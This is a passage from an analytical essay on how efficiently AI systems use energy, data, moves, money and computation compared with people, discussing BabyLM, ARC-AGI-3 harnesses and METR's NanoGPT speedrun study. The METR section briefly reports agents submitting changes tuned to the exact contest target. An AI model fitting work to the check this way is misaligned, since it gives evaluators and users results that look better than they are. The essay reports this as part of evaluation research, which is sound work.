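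The paper's close match with the limit is therefore weak evidence. The paper treats the brain's peak rate as its usual rate, and nothing suggests that a synapse erases 128 bits whenever a signal arrives. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons are meaningful only when researchers state what the system includes, what task it performs and which resources they count. Comparing two machines on the same task is easier, because we can measure the joules each uses without deciding how many bits it erased.

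### Better hardware and better methods

During the argument over Cannell's posts, a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had never claimed an AI could make its chips more physically efficient by rewriting its own code. Better code reduces the number of operations, and better chips reduce the energy each one takes. Cannell answered that a very large improvement has to come from some combination of the two, and that he considers the brain's methods reasonably efficient as well. He admits this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative". He cites language models, which have borne out his expectation that large networks would become intelligent mainly through more training, without much clever design. Their success is good evidence that scale works, but it doesn't rule out a much better method.

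Machines also don't have to use as little energy as brains. Birds may fly further than jets on the same energy, but a jet is faster and carries passengers. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine running a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, Aaronson's fast Einstein could then do a thousand years of thinking for less than $9,000 in electricity. For this reason, a commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* saw little point in the dispute about energy. The chips would cost much more than the electricity, at least at first. Cannell calculates that a graphics chip from 2021 could do about as much arithmetic as a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory.

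Yudkowsky's clearest example of a poor method is that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If someone manages it in a minute, her brain uses 1,200 joules, enough to erase about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits at Landauer's limit. The method taught in schools takes nine single-digit multiplications and a few additions, which a simple circuit can do in perhaps a thousand operations on single bits. Even if every step in her brain used the least energy that physics allows, she would still use vastly more than the problem requires.

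Her brain also does many other things during that minute, such as seeing and keeping her upright, and it evolved for those rather than for arithmetic. Cannell's best evidence about the brain's methods comes from vision, where the brain recognises objects in close to the smallest possible number of successive steps. One of his critics accepts this but replies that it isn't evidence about general reasoning. There may therefore be little room for better methods in vision. There is certainly enormous room in arithmetic, and nobody has measured how much there is in scientific research.

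## A child and a language model learning from experience

Human brains seem to use experience sparingly, as well as energy. But the size of the gap between a child and a language model, and even whether there is one, depends on how we measure experience. Children learn to talk after hearing far less language than developers use to train a language model, and many people take this as proof that current AI learns inefficiently.

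### Counting words and counting bytes

Children hear an estimated 100,000 to about a million words a month, so a twelve-year-old may have heard anywhere from 14 million to 144 million. A common round figure is 100 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that language models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, which fits older models trained on about a trillion words. Developers now train large models on about 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about 15 trillion words, or 150,000 times a child's 100 million.

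Dwarkesh Patel, who questioned Deutsch about universality, estimates in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that leading models train on close to a million times as many tokens as a person hears and sees by adulthood. He assumes that a person takes in 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens, and that the models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A million is near the top of his range, but with 20 trillion training tokens the ratio would be 100,000.

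The August 2026 news article *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) drew on interviews in *MIT Technology Review* rather than on a new experiment. In one, the cognitive scientist Michael Frank estimated that toddlers start to form sentences after 10 to 30 million words. He said that training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 30 million words would produce only "a nonsense generator".

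Yann LeCun objects that such counts leave out nearly everything a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, as LeCun estimates, they have carried roughly 100 terabytes in that time. By this measure the child has had more data than the model, whose twenty trillion training tokens, at three bytes each, come to 60 terabytes.

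| What we count | Person | Model | Model's data relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard by age 12 | 100 million | 20 trillion | 200,000 times |
| Language by adulthood, in tokens (Patel) | 200 million | 20 trillion | 100,000 times |
| Language and senses by adulthood, in tokens (Patel) | about 100 billion | 20 trillion | 200 times |
| Bytes by age four (LeCun) | 100 terabytes | 60 terabytes | 0.6 times |

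The third row comes from a rough estimate of Patel's that sensory experience would add up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Why neither count is neutral

There is much less to learn from a byte of visual input than from a byte of text. What we see hardly changes from one moment to the next, and we could predict most of the changes. By LeCun's figures, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in as many bytes as a billion words of text contain, but she learns almost nothing.

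Patel points to people who lack a sense, and Steven Byrnes makes the same argument in the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). Byrnes thinks that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people who are blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. This is a strong argument against LeCun's total, but it doesn't justify counting only words. One per cent of 100 terabytes is still more than a thousand times the size of all the words a child hears, written out as text. A blind child also learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, while a model trained only on text has to infer it from other words. Researchers have begun to test models on experience closer to a child's, for example with *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a benchmark Frank helped to develop for models that learn from first-person video.

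Children also choose much of their experience. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes how they crawl towards new toys and point at whatever interests them. A language model in its main stage of training gets whatever text its developers supply. Choosing can save a lot of data because what a learner has just found can guide where it looks next. This is also why it is fast to find a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving the part left to search.

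However, a large model learns far more than a child does. It learns dozens of languages and a great deal of law, medicine and programming, more than anyone could learn in a lifetime. If it learned a thousand subjects as well as a person learns one, it would have used only 200 times as much text per subject as a child. But nobody knows how to divide knowledge into equal subjects, so we can't confidently correct the ratio of the model's text to the child's this way.

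### What evolution supplied

Priors are the knowledge or structure a learner has before it starts a task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of the difference in sample efficiency between people and machines to priors. A teenager may learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but unlike a new network, she has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

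A 2018 experiment suggests how much priors help. Rachit Dubey and his colleagues asked people to play a simple video game with ladders, spikes and keys, then changed its appearance so that players could no longer recognise the objects. Hiding all the main visual cues at once raised the time people needed from under two minutes to more than twenty, and made their exploration almost random. A learning program in a related game was largely unaffected by several such changes, because it had started with no knowledge of what the objects were for. People didn't inherit their knowledge of ladders and keys, so the experiment measures the value of priors in general rather than the value of evolution.

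Evolution can't have supplied a finished mind, because the genome is too small. In his essay, Patel puts its size at 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome actually holds only about 750 megabytes, because each of its three billion letters has four possible values and so carries two bits. This strengthens his argument. He concludes that evolution found good settings for learning, and that the equivalent of training still happens during a person's life.

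Good settings could help a great deal, because a short method can save an enormous amount of work, as the sorting programs did. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests that the genome mainly contributes built-in rewards, such as curiosity and the pleasure of company, which direct what a child learns. Experiments with machines provide some evidence for this. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, players have to explore for a long time before they score any points, and many learning programs made no progress. Agent57, a program that received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, exceeded the standard human score.

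Patel also argues that priors can't explain why a model still needs so many examples to learn new skills after its main training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay for huge numbers of worked examples in every field. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that a trained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example, or new software after reading the manual once. This is true, but the model doesn't keep what it learned once the text is no longer in its input, unless developers train it further.

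Byrnes makes a better objection, that no known general learning method could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, reading books and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, car companies would have used it. The essay's author replied that such a system might be too large for a car's computer, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even if this optimistic guess is right, the program would still need far more than 30 hours of driving.

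### Training models on a child's share of words

Another way to compare the two is to give a model about as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that started in 2023, aims to do this. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, using material such as children's stories, film subtitles and recorded conversations. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* likens the scale to what a child hears up to the age of 13. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total text a model trains on, counting repeats, to ten times these amounts. But they don't limit the number of calculations, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, so the competition mainly measures sample efficiency.

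*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models, whose results varied greatly from one skill to another. In a test of grammar, a model has to prefer sentences like "the keys are on the table" to ones like "the keys is on the table". Some of the small models did about as well on this as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. But on reading and reasoning tasks they did worse than both Llama and people, and on elementary knowledge of the world they scored only a few points above the 50% that guessing would give. Another paper from the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at recognising what makes a remark helpful or relevant in conversation.

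A single ratio such as 200,000 doesn't show these differences. The extra trillions of words seem to add little to a model's grasp of English grammar, but they add a lot to its knowledge of the world. A model might therefore need hardly more text than a child to learn one part of language and vastly more to learn another.

Progress in the competition has been modest. In the 2025 track with 100 million words, the best entry scored 58.4 on language tasks, while a baseline model based on the previous year's winner scored 63.0. In the track with 10 million words, the winner beat the strongest baseline of this kind by one point, using a method that focuses training on the words the model predicts least accurately. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between the amount of computation and scores in either track.

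The 2026 round uses a different set of tests, so its scores aren't comparable with those of earlier rounds. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to run much of the research. Their entry had the highest public score in the 10-million-word track on 8 September, at 42.25, and the best entry from another team had 41.80. The ten models they compare scored between 36 and 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, and random guessing would score 37.5.

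In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) made a larger gain by changing the text. They used a language model to summarise the English material and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Their model scored 11 points above their baseline and was in first place in the multilingual track when they submitted it. The method still relies partly on a large amount of data, because the model that rewrote the text had trained on far more than 100 million words. But children also depend on more experienced speakers, and parents simplify what they say to them. Some entrants have found, however, that training on speech addressed to children makes models do worse on standard tests.

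### Learning more from the same text

AI companies have a practical reason to care about this problem. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation companies use for the main stage of training grows fourfold. The researchers therefore asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens and no limit on computation.

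The usual methods soon fail under these conditions. A model stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters. If it has too many of them, or goes through the text too many times, it starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. Kim and colleagues prevented this mainly by using much stronger weight decay, a penalty on parameters that keeps their values small. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one, and with weight decay this strong, predictions kept improving as models got larger.

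They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the best result they projected for a single model of any size, possibly because each model learns different patterns in the text. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined. This figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, but some of the benefit is achievable in practice. They trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

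Giving an already trained model more mathematical text produced a larger saving. A group of models did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion, a reported 17.5-fold saving.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of how much computation it takes to learn more from the same data. With 100 million tokens, an earlier method did best at about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and got worse with more computation. The paper's method adjusts the training settings to the size of the model and the number of passes through the data, and averages several models. At 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, it reduced perplexity from about 28.5 to 24.5. A perplexity of 24.5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 24.5 equally likely next tokens.

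That is a 14% improvement, using ten times as much computation as the earlier method, which already used a lot. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 million tokens would suit a model with 5 million parameters. Training that model would take about six operations per parameter for each token, or 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP in total. Baron and colleagues used about 30,000 times as much.

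*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* collects several other methods. In one, a model writes new documents on the themes of existing ones, then trains on both. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that would have come from 20 times as much original text. The program Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of *Minecraft* to predict what would happen next, then practised inside its own predictions. It found diamonds without playing the real game, and did better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data.

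| Method | Saving in data | Cost in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Going through the same text four times | nearly 4 times | About the same as one pass through four times as much text |
| Strong weight decay and averaged models (Kim and colleagues) | 5.17 times | Unlimited, because the figure is an extrapolation |
| Averaged models on mathematical text (Kim and colleagues) | 17.5 times | Several models, each making repeated passes |
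| Practising inside a learned copy of *Minecraft* | more than 100 times | Building the copy, then all the imagined practice |

### How far sample efficiency could rise

These gains are small next to a ratio of 200,000. Closing that gap would take more than seven successive fivefold savings, and savings don't simply multiply, because two methods may extract the same information from the text. Patel also doubts that leading models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks they have improved mainly because companies added more and better data. His evidence is that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by questioning a model, but they can't copy its training tricks that way. His inference is plausible but not conclusive, since tricks also spread through publications and staff who change jobs.

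Some people expect larger models to close the gap, because larger models learn more from each example and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses. Patel replies with a formula for a model's prediction error from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022:

error = E + A/N<sup>0.34</sup> + B/D<sup>0.28</sup>.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between size and data to minimize error, the term with N ends up 0.82 times as large as the term with D. An infinitely large model would remove the term with N, so the term with D could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the error. That term changes slowly with D, so the data needed would fall by a factor of 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that humans must be on a different curve.

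He is right that, under this formula, size alone can't close the gap. But the formula only describes training in which the model sees each token once. Kim and colleagues found that averaging several models beat the projected limit for a single infinitely large one. Changing the method can therefore move the limit, though nobody has yet moved it by a factor of a thousand.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most further savings in data will require more computation for each example. If so, a machine that learned language from 100 million words would use data more efficiently than today's models but might use computation and energy less efficiently. Byrnes instead thinks that much better learning methods remain undiscovered, and that a single gaming graphics card could eventually train a system with human-level intelligence. The brain learns from a child's experience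 on 20 watts, which favours Byrnes, but we can't infer from this how easily engineers could find its method or how well that method would run on their chips.

A machine could be more sample-efficient than a human, but how much more depends on the subject. Someone who remembers a new word after hearing it twice is already almost as efficient as possible, because any learner must encounter the word at least once. The same is true of names, dates and other arbitrary facts. Chess is different because the rules already determine which moves are good. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play from the rules, without studying human games, so in one sense it needed no outside experience. Byrnes would still count the 40 million games it played against itself as experience. Many problems in medicine lie between these cases, because better reasoning could get more out of existing records but could not reveal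 a side effect that nobody has recorded.

### Whether the gap matters

A company can afford to train an inefficient learner if it can copy the result. Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train him, and even once trained, he could work on only one project at a time. An AI can go through that much code, and the company that trains it can spread the cost over billions of uses. If a model needs 100,000 times as much experience as a person but a million copies of it are put to work, the experience per copy is a tenth of what a person needs.

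This works best for common tasks, where companies can buy or generate examples. Patel describes firms that hire hundreds of experts for a single skill, and models that make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task. It works less well in jobs that regularly involve problems unlike any in the training data. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote, partly because AI will make their work more valuable.

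## People and AI agents on the same tasks

We can give a person and a model the same unfamiliar task and measure the resources each uses, however much experience went into training the model. The ARC-AGI tests now count moves in games that neither has seen before. Another experiment counts the dollars that people and AI agents spend on improving a program. An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal in steps and sees the result of each step before taking the next.

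### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), where he objected to measuring intelligence by skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can infer that she could learn many other things too. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the skill. Engineers who can build in unlimited knowledge or provide unlimited training data can make a system as skilled as they like, even if it is poor at learning.

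Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, it is the average over a range of tasks of

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is high when a task requires much that the training examples don't show. Priors are what the system has from the start, and they count only as far as they help with the task. Experience is the relevant information the system received while learning. The Legg–Hutter measure, by contrast, gives an agent full credit for rewards it earns with knowledge it already had.

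Suppose a person and a model reach the same skill at a new game, so the numerator is 0.6 for both, and each needs 0.2 units of experience. If both have priors of 0.1, both score 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. But if the model trained on hundreds of similar games and its priors are 0.4, it scores 0.6/(0.4 + 0.2), or 1, half the person's score.

The formula depends on priors, which nobody can measure in a trained model. Formally, priors depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in every case. Inspecting the model doesn't help much, because its knowledge is spread over billions of parameters. We can't measure a person's priors any better. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to designing tests than as something to calculate.

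Chollet designed his own test to avoid the problem by requiring only knowledge that everyone has from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. If a person and an AI agent both have the knowledge a puzzle requires and neither has seen similar puzzles, their priors roughly cancel out.

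Models have probably been trained on similar puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given puzzles as tables of numbers and correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, but we can't tell from this how much they helped.

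### Counting moves

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and keep most of the games private. They also made the private games unlike the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

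Only moves that affect the game count, and the player can think for as long as it likes between them. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level at their first attempt. The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. If the baseline is *h* moves and an agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

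(*h*/*a*)².

An agent that needs 20 moves where people need 10 scores 25%, not 50%. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, so any level it completes scores at least 4%. Later levels count more because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, an agent that plays the first as efficiently as a person and fails the second scores 1/15, or 6.7%.

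The score also has an upper limit. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, puts the maximum for one level at 1.15 after squaring, though the formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring. Under the official program, an agent reaches the maximum when it uses 7% fewer moves than the baseline, and its score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. An agent that needed a tenth of the moves would therefore score no higher for a whole game than one that only just matched people. The score shows whether an agent has caught up with people, but we need the move counts to see how far ahead it is.

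The baseline is also more demanding than "the average person" suggests, because it excludes everyone who got stuck. When the foundation says humans can solve all the games, it means that some people solved each one. A person chosen at random would probably fail several.

### From 0.50% to 100%

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% in the foundation's revised results from April. Its successor, Opus 5, reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's score is about 125 times that of Opus 4.6, but this ratio overstates how much more efficiently it used moves, because squaring exaggerates differences and a model also gains points by completing levels that earlier models never finished.

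Astra scored 99.9% on the same private games with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its moves. Later models have shown similar gaps between harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's year-end results, attributes that score to the Provider Adapter and gives lower scores for the Standard harness.

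| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

At its highest reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure it was about twice as efficient as the typical successful player. No mind could be a thousand times as efficient at these games, because each level takes a minimum number of moves, even for someone who already knows it. If a level takes at least 10 moves and people need 30 the first time they play it, a perfect player would be only three times as efficient.

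ARC Prize found that the best models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play it about as efficiently as people do. A model can therefore play well on the levels it understands and still have a low average score. The foundation had expected AI to waste moves even on games it could solve, and programs that try one move after another still do.

### Where the model ends

With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when a game gets too long. Astra wrote good notes, in a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans, but they were a poor substitute for the lost reasoning.

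Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 percentage points more than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technology around it, and the foundation replied that a shared set-up keeps comparisons between companies fair.

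Both are right, but they answer different questions. Nobody would test a person by wiping her memory after every move, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. But a harness can contain much more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one for Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the public games. It raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score stayed at 0%. The researchers had supplied strategies that contributed a lot to the success in the first game, so it would be odd to credit all of it to the model.

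Tools that a model makes for itself are harder to classify. In a third harness, Astra could write and run programs, and for a maze game with guards it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the patrols. The human players had neither a computer nor a scratch pad. We could reasonably count these programs as part of Astra, as we count a method of mental arithmetic as part of the person who invented it, or we could say that Astra had better equipment. Anyone comparing efficiency has to specify which memory and tools belong to the mind, and whether to count the resources they use.

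### The price of a game

Counting moves leaves out the cost of thinking, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also plots scores against cost per task. The figures below are the foundation's total costs divided by 55, the number of games in the private set used for GPT-6 Astra.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
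| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

In the Provider Adapter, every increase in reasoning effort made the games cheaper. The model has to reread the state of the game after each move, and it presumably wastes fewer moves when it thinks more before each one.

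Human players were much cheaper than Astra. They received $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed. If they completed every game, each one cost about $18, while Astra's best run cost $342 per game, 19 times as much. Even if people completed only one game in three, each completed game would cost about $43, an eighth of Astra's cost. Astra was therefore about twice as efficient as people in moves but far less efficient in money.

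ARC Prize also suggests comparing Astra's cost with the cost of the electricity that would power a brain for the length of a game, which it puts at 0.067 cents. But the price of using Astra also covers chips and buildings, so for a like-for-like comparison we would need to know how much electricity Astra itself used.

### METR's expenditure horizon

A comparison at one price can also mislead, because people and agents can usually do better by spending more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon on a problem, which is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement (METR, 2026). The agent gives better value on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones.

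METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 successive records. The contest suits the measure because progress has been fairly steady and checking a new record takes little computing time.

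To estimate what people spend, METR interviewed two leading contestants. They remembered spending about 142 hours on six records that cut the time by a total of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours from the code and discussions behind the records, which gave 10 hours for each 1%. These estimates were too low for the records METR could check, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

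The contestants' true cost could be much higher. One contestant had spent another 500 hours or so over the year thinking and talking about the contest, and several ideas came from published research that other people had paid for. METR also counted the cost of the agents' graphics chips but not the contestants'. That probably matters less, because the same contestant spent only about $3,000 on chips for 18 records.

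Six models then worked on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 graphics chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks its own harness was wasteful.

Training times vary a little by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that only look faster. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both models had a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and the two best were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

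| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Real speed-up | about 1% | about 1.5% |
| Share of the speed-up fit for the contest | about 50% | about 60% |
| Horizon if people pay $1,000 for each 1% | $160 | $120 |
| Horizon if people pay $2,500 for each 1% | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Horizon if people pay $10,000 for each 1% | $9,400 | $14,400 |

METR's main estimate is that people would have achieved a speed-up of about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged which of the agents' changes were good enough to include. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model had found by studying its own training logs. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs", and rejected some that worked only because the agent had fitted them to the exact target.

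The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of what people cost. If they cost ten times as much, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 120 times as long, and at the lowest estimate GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus 4.8. METR expected the size of the speed-up at the crossing point to be more stable than the budget. It is stable between the two higher estimates, where Opus 4.8 crosses the human line at speed-ups of 1.3% and 1.4%, but at the lowest estimate it crosses at only 0.12%.

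Prior knowledge was a problem here too. In earlier runs, METR had started from a record set in November 2024, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". It was drawing on later records that had taken people many hours to discover, without having to spend that time itself. METR excluded those runs from its results and chose a starting point late enough that none of the models had prior knowledge of any later records.

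The results are already dated. The Decoder notes that METR hadn't tested Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra came out even later. METR also tested agents only on their own. People assisted by agents might do better than people or agents working alone, but METR would need another experiment to find out.

### Two curves that cross

Even if an agent beats a person for $1,000, two runs of the agent for $2,000 may not achieve twice as much. METR compares this to picking apples. Someone who can reach only the low branches may clear them quickly, but a second picker of the same height will find nothing left. A taller picker who is slower at first can keep going. Similarly, an agent may quickly find every improvement of the kinds it is good at and then run out.

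We can describe such a pair with two simple curves. Suppose that *x* is the budget in thousands of dollars, and that the person achieves a speed-up of 0.4*x* per cent, which is METR's rate of $2,500 for each 1%. Suppose the agent achieves

1.6*x*/(*x* + 1) per cent.

The agent's curve rises steeply at first but never reaches 1.6%.

| Budget | Person | Agent | Agent's result divided by person's |
|---|---|---|---|
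| $600 | 0.24% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1 |
| $7,000 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.5 |
| $15,000 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 0.25 |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With a budget of $600, the agent is two and a half times as efficient as the person, but with $15,000 it is a quarter as efficient. The ratio also varies if we fix the result instead of the budget. A 0.6% speed-up costs $600 from the agent and $1,500 from the person, while a 1.4% speed-up costs $7,000 from the agent and $3,500 from the person. A 2% speed-up costs $5,000 from the person, and the agent can't achieve it at any price.

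A buyer who can employ both should stop paying the agent well before its horizon. After the first $1,000, another dollar spent on the agent buys less than a dollar spent on the person. Suppose the buyer wants a speed-up of 2.8%, which would cost $7,000 from the person alone. If the agent provides the first 0.8% for $1,000 and the person provides the other 2% for $5,000, the buyer saves $1,000. If the agent continues to its horizon, it provides 1.2% for $3,000, the person provides 1.6% for $4,000, and the buyer saves nothing. (This assumes that the agent's work doesn't make the person's harder.)

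According to METR's survey of ways to measure ability, one ratio is enough to compare an agent with a person only if the agent reaches every result with the same fraction of the resources the person would use. Aaronson's sped-up Einstein meets this condition for time, but real systems often don't. The survey cites research on successive generations of models, which found that newer models improved mainly by completing tasks older ones couldn't or by completing tasks more reliably, and less by using fewer resources.

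An agent could also beat people at every budget. There would then be no crossing point and the horizon would be of no use, but we could still ask how many times as much people would have to spend to get a particular result. On ARC-AGI-3, people were more efficient than Astra, at least in money. They could complete the games for much less than Astra cost, and a horizon wouldn't have shown how much less.

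### The cost of longer tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord found similar curves in December 2025 when he studied what agents cost on programming tasks of different lengths. He used METR's time horizon for each model, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ord divided an agent's cost by this time to get the price of having it do work that takes a person an hour.

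A human programmer cost about $120 an hour whether the task was short or long. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but about $120 on tasks that take them two hours, which erased its ninefold cost advantage. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 at the limit of its ability, where it still failed half the time. The survey describes a measure that divides the cost of an attempt by the chance of success. By that measure, the $350 becomes $700, assuming that someone can recognise the failures for free.

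Ord also compared different models and found that those capable of longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. If that trend continued, part of the growth in time horizons would come from greater spending, and the longest tasks would at first be too expensive to give to a machine. He compared this to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than what is practical.

The evidence for the trend is thin. Ord had data on only a few models, and some of the prices were estimates. Readers of his essay objected that the cost of a long task depends on how the harness manages the model's memory, and the ARC results later suggested the same. Better results sometimes cost more and sometimes cost less. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that on an earlier version of ARC, one system scored 37.6% for $2.20 a task and another scored 54% for $30. With GPT-6 Astra nine months later, the change of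 harness raised the score and lowered the cost.

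## The same ability from less computation

A program's price depends on chips, electricity and profit margins as well as on how well the program works. To compare the programs alone, we can fix a level of ability and count the computation each needs to reach it. Chess is the easiest place to start because Elo ratings are an agreed measure of ability.

### Chess programs on fast and slow computers

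Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2018 DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a free program that was then one of the strongest in the world. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 60,000, yet AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. A human master examines perhaps three positions a second at most.

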